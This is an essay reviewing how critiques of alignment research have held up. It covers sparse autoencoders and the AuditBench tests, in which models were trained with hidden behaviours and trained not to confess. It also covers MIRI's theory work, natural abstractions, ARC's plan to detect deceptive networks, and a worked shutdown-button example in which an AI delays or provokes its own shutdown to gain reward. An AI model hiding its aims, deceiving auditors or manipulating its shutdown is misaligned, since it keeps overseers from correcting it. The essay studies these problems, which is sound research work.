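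In one example, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. The graph suggested that it picked a rhyming word before starting the line, then wrote the line to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the planned word, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. This result met a standard that much of the work Casper criticised did not, because the researchers made a prediction from the internal evidence and confirmed it with an experiment.

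This work met only part of his standard. Knowing that a model plans its rhymes does not make the model safer, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the DeepMind team cited the discovery of planning as a success for this family of tools, but it saw such successes as evidence that incomplete understanding can be useful, and thought nearly complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach.

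### Can interpretability find what other methods miss?

Casper wanted benchmarks that compare interpretability with competing methods on the same task, and researchers have now built some. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four versions for each, combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess.

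An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and repeated each investigation 16 times, for 896 investigations per tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Investigator's extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helper model writes varied passages for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
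| Helper model gets the target to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Helper model supplies varied openings for the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| None, only ordinary conversation | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without examining the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that do examine internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They brought no such gain on models with the stronger training, which is discouraging because auditors most need to catch models that hide their aims well.

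Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that even when an internal tool produced good evidence, the investigator could fail to use it, ignore it among the noise or not turn it into a correct guess. The results therefore do not show that the tools found nothing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better model might get more from the same tools.

Averages can also hide a tool's usefulness. With Petri, the investigator did slightly worse overall than with conversation alone. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 with conversation alone. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, it succeeded 37 times with Petri and 60 times with conversation alone. An auditor with both tools would therefore have a better chance of finding both behaviours. Two of the tools for examining a model's internals, including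 one that describes activations in ordinary language, each beat conversation alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. But conversation alone is a weak baseline. To learn whether these tools reveal problems that other methods don't, researchers would have to compare them on each behaviour with the best tools that don't use the model's internals.

AuditBench did not test circuit tracing, but in a separate comparison of auditing tools, neither circuit tracing nor SAEs gave a reliable benefit. The behaviours in such tests are also artificial, and a fault that develops during ordinary training might look different inside a model.

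Another 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, helps explain why SAEs disappoint. It tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that are mostly wrong.

The evidence up to December 2026 supports Casper's criticism of SAEs more clearly than Segerie's criticism of the whole field. Simple methods that use a model's internals, such as linear probes and steering, already work well for some safety tasks. There is still no good evidence that detailed reverse engineering finds important faults that simpler methods miss. This could change, since Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of interpretability tools, reports that researchers gave up hoping for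 a single correct technique and that the field is starting to feel exciting again.

### Did criticism or experiment change researchers' minds?

Criticism alone did not stop researchers from working on SAEs. In 2023, Nanda discussed Casper's objections with him and commented on Segerie's essay, but his team still spent much of the next year on SAEs. According to Casper, Anthropic's interpretability researchers also knew about his complaint before they published the 2024 paper that he thought ignored it.

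The experiments had a more visible effect. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own negative result would not have been enough to make them change direction, but that other teams had found similar problems when using SAEs to classify text, remove knowledge from models or steer them. The team later said it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without testing SAEs on practical tasks.

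The critics influenced which experiments people ran. In Google DeepMind's essay, the team thanks Casper, Potts, Buck Shlegeris, Jacob Steinhardt and others for making its main points earlier and influencing its thinking. The team also credits its colleague Shah with having been right about many of those points well before it was. Critics and practitioners were never fully separate. Casper and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of the field. Casper's standard has also spread. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that people should judge interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

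The 2025 shallow review came out too early to show whether most researchers ignored all this. It lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and related tools, but only three in the entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). One of those three is DeepMind's call for a change of direction, published only about two weeks before the review, so other researchers had no time to respond. The negative SAE results were also only months old, and many of the year's papers would have been under way before those results appeared.

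The labels also exaggerate the difference, because a paper that shows SAEs failing still counts as a paper about SAEs, and research on probes or steering can appear under other headings. The count is better evidence of how popular SAEs had become by 2025 than of how researchers responded to the criticism. A better measure of that response would be the number of new SAE papers in 2026 and how many of them compare SAEs with a strong alternative.

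## How have critiques of theoretical agendas held up?

Experiments changed some researchers' minds about sparse autoencoders. Theoretical agendas rarely allow such experiments, because much of the work concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. Reviewers have instead judged how impressive the theorems are and whether they support their authors' claims about them.

### Outside experts read MIRI's papers

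The most thorough review of this kind was Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered especially good, all from its agent foundations agenda. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people.

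Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read each of the four results that existed as papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who both later helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Its programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

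Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clearest exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar; its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

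MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its work had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss it. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' low opinion was weak evidence about progress and better evidence that MIRI could not explain the value of its research to experts in the time a funder could reasonably pay for.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but decided instead to give $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because MIRI had worked on the problem for many years while few others did. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the problem, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was its largest to date.

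Open Philanthropy greatly increased its funding for MIRI after a result that the outside reviewers had not seen. MIRI had asked it to keep one of the five results confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. That result became *Logical Induction*, which helped MIRI win a three-year, $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy (2017). At $1.25 million a year, the grant was close to the amount Open Philanthropy had refused a year earlier. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further $2.65 million over two years.

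*Logical Induction* answered the complaint about technical quality better than the complaint about relevance.

### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's reply

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, explained the doubt about relevance in more detail. Highly reliable agent design is MIRI's name for trying to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from basic principles. As Dewey understood the case for it, people may be unable to correct an AI system once it is powerful enough. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic, so they need that account before they build the system.

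Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms to prevent or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest existing work was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it inspired them, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI promised.

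He also expected a very promising theory to have more admirers among AI researchers. He recognised that this argument could mislead, because he considered MIRI's work on decision theory a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he trusted a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory work closely and liked it, and he had no similar group for the rest of the agenda.

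Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to 10% because he thought other approaches were more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of MIRI's work, since other funders were likely to neglect it, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

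Soares replied that the mistakes he feared were like a decision the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. He didn't expect most design flaws in an AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work, or that its developers would notice it was misaligned and be unable to fix it.

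Soares also explained that MIRI did not choose problems to prevent particular failures. It studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and a general understanding of such reasoning should help with many failures at once. He thought the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing showed the usefulness of basic theory better than AIXI did. As with Ngo's defence of interpretability, a funder could not use this argument to recognise useful theory in advance, and Soares did not name a failure that the research should be able to prevent by a given date.

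Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach, the main basis for Dewey's preferred alternative, looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that he had described his ideas concretely enough to write code for them, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. The case for MIRI's agenda remained hard to state precisely. Five years later, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) were still sorting out the different arguments people had made for it.

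Dewey's doubt about applicability looks right so far, because there is no sign that the companies that built today's large neural networks relied on MIRI's theories. His hopes for the alternative have held up less well. Training on human approval became standard, but he wanted to apply it to a model's reasoning, and Google's accidental penalty suggests that this can teach a model to hide things. If so, Dewey had less reason to halve his estimate.

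### Did MIRI stop for the reasons its critics gave?

In December 2020, MIRI gave up a mostly secret programme that was separate from the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed. The programme was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks, and MIRI ended it because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it. The agent foundations team continued until 2024, when it and MIRI parted ways. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a superintelligence.

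MIRI and its critics came to agree that the research was progressing slowly. Open Philanthropy found "relatively limited progress" in 2016, and MIRI later concluded that progress would not come in time. They also both became concerned about deep learning, which was advancing much faster than the theory.

Dewey and MIRI disagreed about what would follow if the theory failed. Dewey thought other alignment research could probably make up for it. MIRI did not become more confident in the alternatives when it stopped its theoretical research, and Soares and Yudkowsky now argue that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. If they are right, the critics correctly predicted that MIRI's research would not be ready, but were wrong to think that developers could do without it.

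### Natural abstractions and the missing theorems

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, reviewed John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the plan from outside MIRI that Soares had liked best in 2022. Chan, Lang and Jenner discussed a draft with Wentworth and wrote full proofs of two theorems that he had only sketched. He had published the sketches about a year and a half earlier, hoping that a mathematician would tidy up the details, but none had.

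They divided the agenda into two claims. The first is that many different minds learn similar concepts. For example, different minds might track a gear's speed, mass or temperature, but none would track the exact motion of one atom inside it. The second is that mathematicians can define these shared concepts as information that is repeated across many parts of a system.

The central criticism was that the theorems did not support the most important claims. No theorem showed that different minds would learn the same concepts, or that those concepts would be separate instead of blending together. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a short summary can capture whatever information about a system matters far away, but the theorems didn't address how short the summary would be.

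One of the theorems shows that, over an infinite distance, a system either preserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely. But most useful concepts matter only at limited distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives over infinite distances would leave it out.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also showed that the definition depends on how a system is described. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the description lists their positions, it contains redundant information, because either position is enough to determine which side the other particle is on. If it instead lists their midpoint and the distance between them, that redundancy can disappear, although the particles have not changed.

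A more important gap for alignment is that two minds can hold the same information in forms that neither can translate, just as an encrypted message contains all the information in the original. Even if an AI learned the same concepts as people in this sense, people might be unable to find those concepts inside it.

Wentworth accepted more of this than he disputed, as the table shows.

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply |
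|---|---|
| The theorems ignore how minds represent information | Agreed, and had been working mainly on this |
| The theorems concern infinite distances | Agreed, and was working on this too |
| The theorems don't support several key claims | Mostly agreed, and admitted to having been overexcited |
| The definition depends on the choice of variables | Disagreed, because physical influences are local and so favour some descriptions |
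| The arguments are too informal | Partly agreed, but thought that formalising the wrong definitions would waste time |
| There have been few experiments | Had run some small ones, and cared more about finding the right theory than convincing others |

The reply about variables did not persuade the critics, who pointed out that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth later conceded that finite distances had been a harder problem than he expected and that the critics' instincts about them might be better than his.

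The lack of experiments was perhaps the most serious complaint, because Wentworth saw the hypothesis as something to test in the real world. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. The critics thought people studying real neural networks were already making progress on the same question.

That judgment has held up fairly well. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work on the agenda. It lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which machine-learning researchers outside Wentworth's group argue that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth and David Lorell have also continued the theory, with a paper on concepts that stay stable between minds that describe the world differently. Lang, one of the critics, co-wrote another listed paper with Scott Garrabrant,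 who wrote some of the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.

In a later retrospective, one of the three critics stood by the criticisms but was unsure they had done much good. They were mainly meant to correct newcomers' overly optimistic view of Wentworth's agenda, and by then far fewer newcomers were discussing it. The critic suggested that this was because Wentworth had been writing less about it and no longer mentored in the MATS programme, while evaluations and AI control had attracted more interest. The drop in discussion is therefore poor evidence that the critique convinced anyone.

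### An ARC researcher explains why he lost confidence

Chan, Lang and Jenner could read what Wentworth had written, but Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published little about its larger plan, so the most detailed critique of it came from a former employee. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes why he became sceptical after more than a year there. He took some of the blame for the lack of public information, because he had volunteered to write about the plan and kept postponing it. An outside reviewer had little chance of understanding the plan, since even Matolcsi, who worked on it full time, never felt that he fully understood how Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu thought about it.

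ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal calculations. Software would build the explanation during training, and people would not need to understand it. They could use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if it had never done so in a test.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, uses a problem about prime factors to show how ARC's method differs from ordinary testing. Each whole number up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd one, their scores add up to 40. An ordinary sampler would assume that the other numbers are similar and estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's method starts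 from a reason to expect an average of zero and keeps that estimate for the unchecked numbers, so its estimate of the overall average is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

ARC wants to apply the same discipline to AI systems. A thousand good answers would not count as evidence about the next one, because a deceptive model could have given them all. The method would need to find a reason in the network itself to expect good behaviour.

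Matolcsi's main objection concerned facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually write those words together, for reasons that lie in the outside world. ARC's method would have to treat this as a fact about the data that needs no further explanation. But if it treated "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, it would miss the deception it was supposed to find. Matolcsi knew of no good way to tell the two cases apart.

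Explaining more would not solve this problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. Software that looked for the best explanation could use most of its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, and run out before reaching the part of the model that was planning something harmful.

ARC took the criticism unusually well. It supported Matolcsi's writing and recommends the posts on its website. One ARC researcher first suggested that a method for explaining networks would be valuable even without an answer to the Barack Obama problem. After more thought and discussion, he decided that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic use of the method for alignment could avoid the problem.

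Christiano, who had left for government work and returned in 2026, replied that ARC had since changed its plan. It now aims to explain every feature of a network's calculations and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without an explanation. Christiano acknowledged that this change made the plan look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to the earlier stage of explaining the calculations. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

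Matolcsi had identified a real gap in the 2025 plan, and it is too early to know whether the new plan closes it. ARC can estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by running them on samples. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. The 2026 post admitted that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure, and called continued failure "a huge red flag". The post also could not say how ARC's method for detecting suspicious behaviour in individual cases would work, and described it as mostly on hold. This was one of the two uses for explanations that Matolcsi had doubted.

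In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Few theoretical agendas have such a deadline. If ARC still cannot explain trained networks by the summer of 2027, Matolcsi's pessimism will seem much more justified.

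### Checking one result on corrigibility

Critics of a whole agenda can disagree for years about what would count as success. A single theorem should be easier to check, but even that can take a long time, as an exchange in the comments on the 2023 list by Leech and colleagues shows. One commenter asked for a summary of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman's 35-page paper about designing an AI that lets people shut it down. Another spent "a good hour or two" on the paper and wrote a summary.

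In the paper's simplified model, a number counts down to when a person presses a shutdown button. It starts at 6 and normally falls by 1 each step. Before the press, the AI can work normally for a reward of 10, or take one of two actions that each earn 8. One delays the press by making the number fall by only 0.4 in that step, and the other brings it closer by making the number fall by 1.6. The AI can also stay shut down, which earns nothing but is the best choice after the press.

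Without a correction, the AI prefers to delay. Working normally earns 10 and uses one unit of the countdown, while delaying earns 8 and uses only 0.4. The AI also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so it doesn't delay at every opportunity. The table shows its best plan.

| Step | Action | Reward | Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work normally | 10 | 5 |
| 2 to 13 | Delay the press 12 times | 8 each time | 0.2 |
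| 14 | Work normally | 10 | −0.8, so the person has pressed the button |
| 15 onwards | Stay shut down | 0 | No longer matters |

This plan's total value at the start is about 64.2. An AI that never delayed would reach the button press after six steps, with a total of 46.9.

The commenter understood Holtman's solution to be one that Soares and colleagues had already described in 2015. When the person presses the button, the AI receives a compensating reward equal to what it loses by shutting down. An AI that could work forever would value its future rewards at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so the compensating reward is 100. The AI then has no reason to delay the press, because it would lose 2 points of reward with each delay and gain nothing.

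But this AI also has no reason to keep the button working, which Soares and colleagues had listed as a separate requirement. The commenter thought Holtman had tried to fix this by giving the AI a larger reward for staying shut down after the press, but had forgotten to reduce the compensating reward to match. The AI would then be better off after the press than before it, so it would try to cause the press itself.

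To illustrate the alleged flaw, suppose the AI earned 1 point for every step it stayed shut down. Those points would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the press would bring it 110 in total. Working normally until the press would be worth about 105.3. If the AI had an action strong enough to bring the press forward to the next step, it could earn 8 now and 110 one step later, which is worth 8 + 0.9 × 110 = 107, so it would choose the early shutdown. If it received 90 points at the press instead of 100, the early shutdown would be worth only 98, compared with 100 for working normally, and the problem would disappear.

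Holtman replied that he agreed with some of the summary but that the commenter had misread the purpose of the extra reward. It was meant to make the AI preserve the parts it needs to carry out a shutdown, such as its motors, not to make it protect the button. He proposed to protect the button by arranging its physical surroundings. He also denied that the AI would have an incentive to press the button, arguing that such behaviour would have shown up in his simulation and made one of his proofs impossible.

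The simulation may not settle the matter, because the commenter expected the flaw only when the AI could shift the press by a large amount. In the invented example, a shift of 0.6 would bring the press forward by at most one step, gaining too little to make up for the 2 points of lost reward. The proof is a much better defence if it is correct and covers large shifts, but nobody in the discussion checked it. The commenter had warned that the objection came from a quick skim.

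By then, Holtman was busy with European AI policy and no longer followed the forum's theoretical debates. He didn't entirely blame people for neglecting a paper full of dense mathematics, and recommended his later, more accessible versions. He said that whether anyone had solved corrigibility depended on what people meant by "corrigibility" and "solved".

The commenter spent an hour or two on Holtman's paper, about as long as the shallow review team spent on a whole entry in 2024 or 2025. The 2025 edition has about 11 links per agenda. Checking each one that carefully would take roughly 11 to 22 hours per entry, and might still leave disagreements like this one unresolved.
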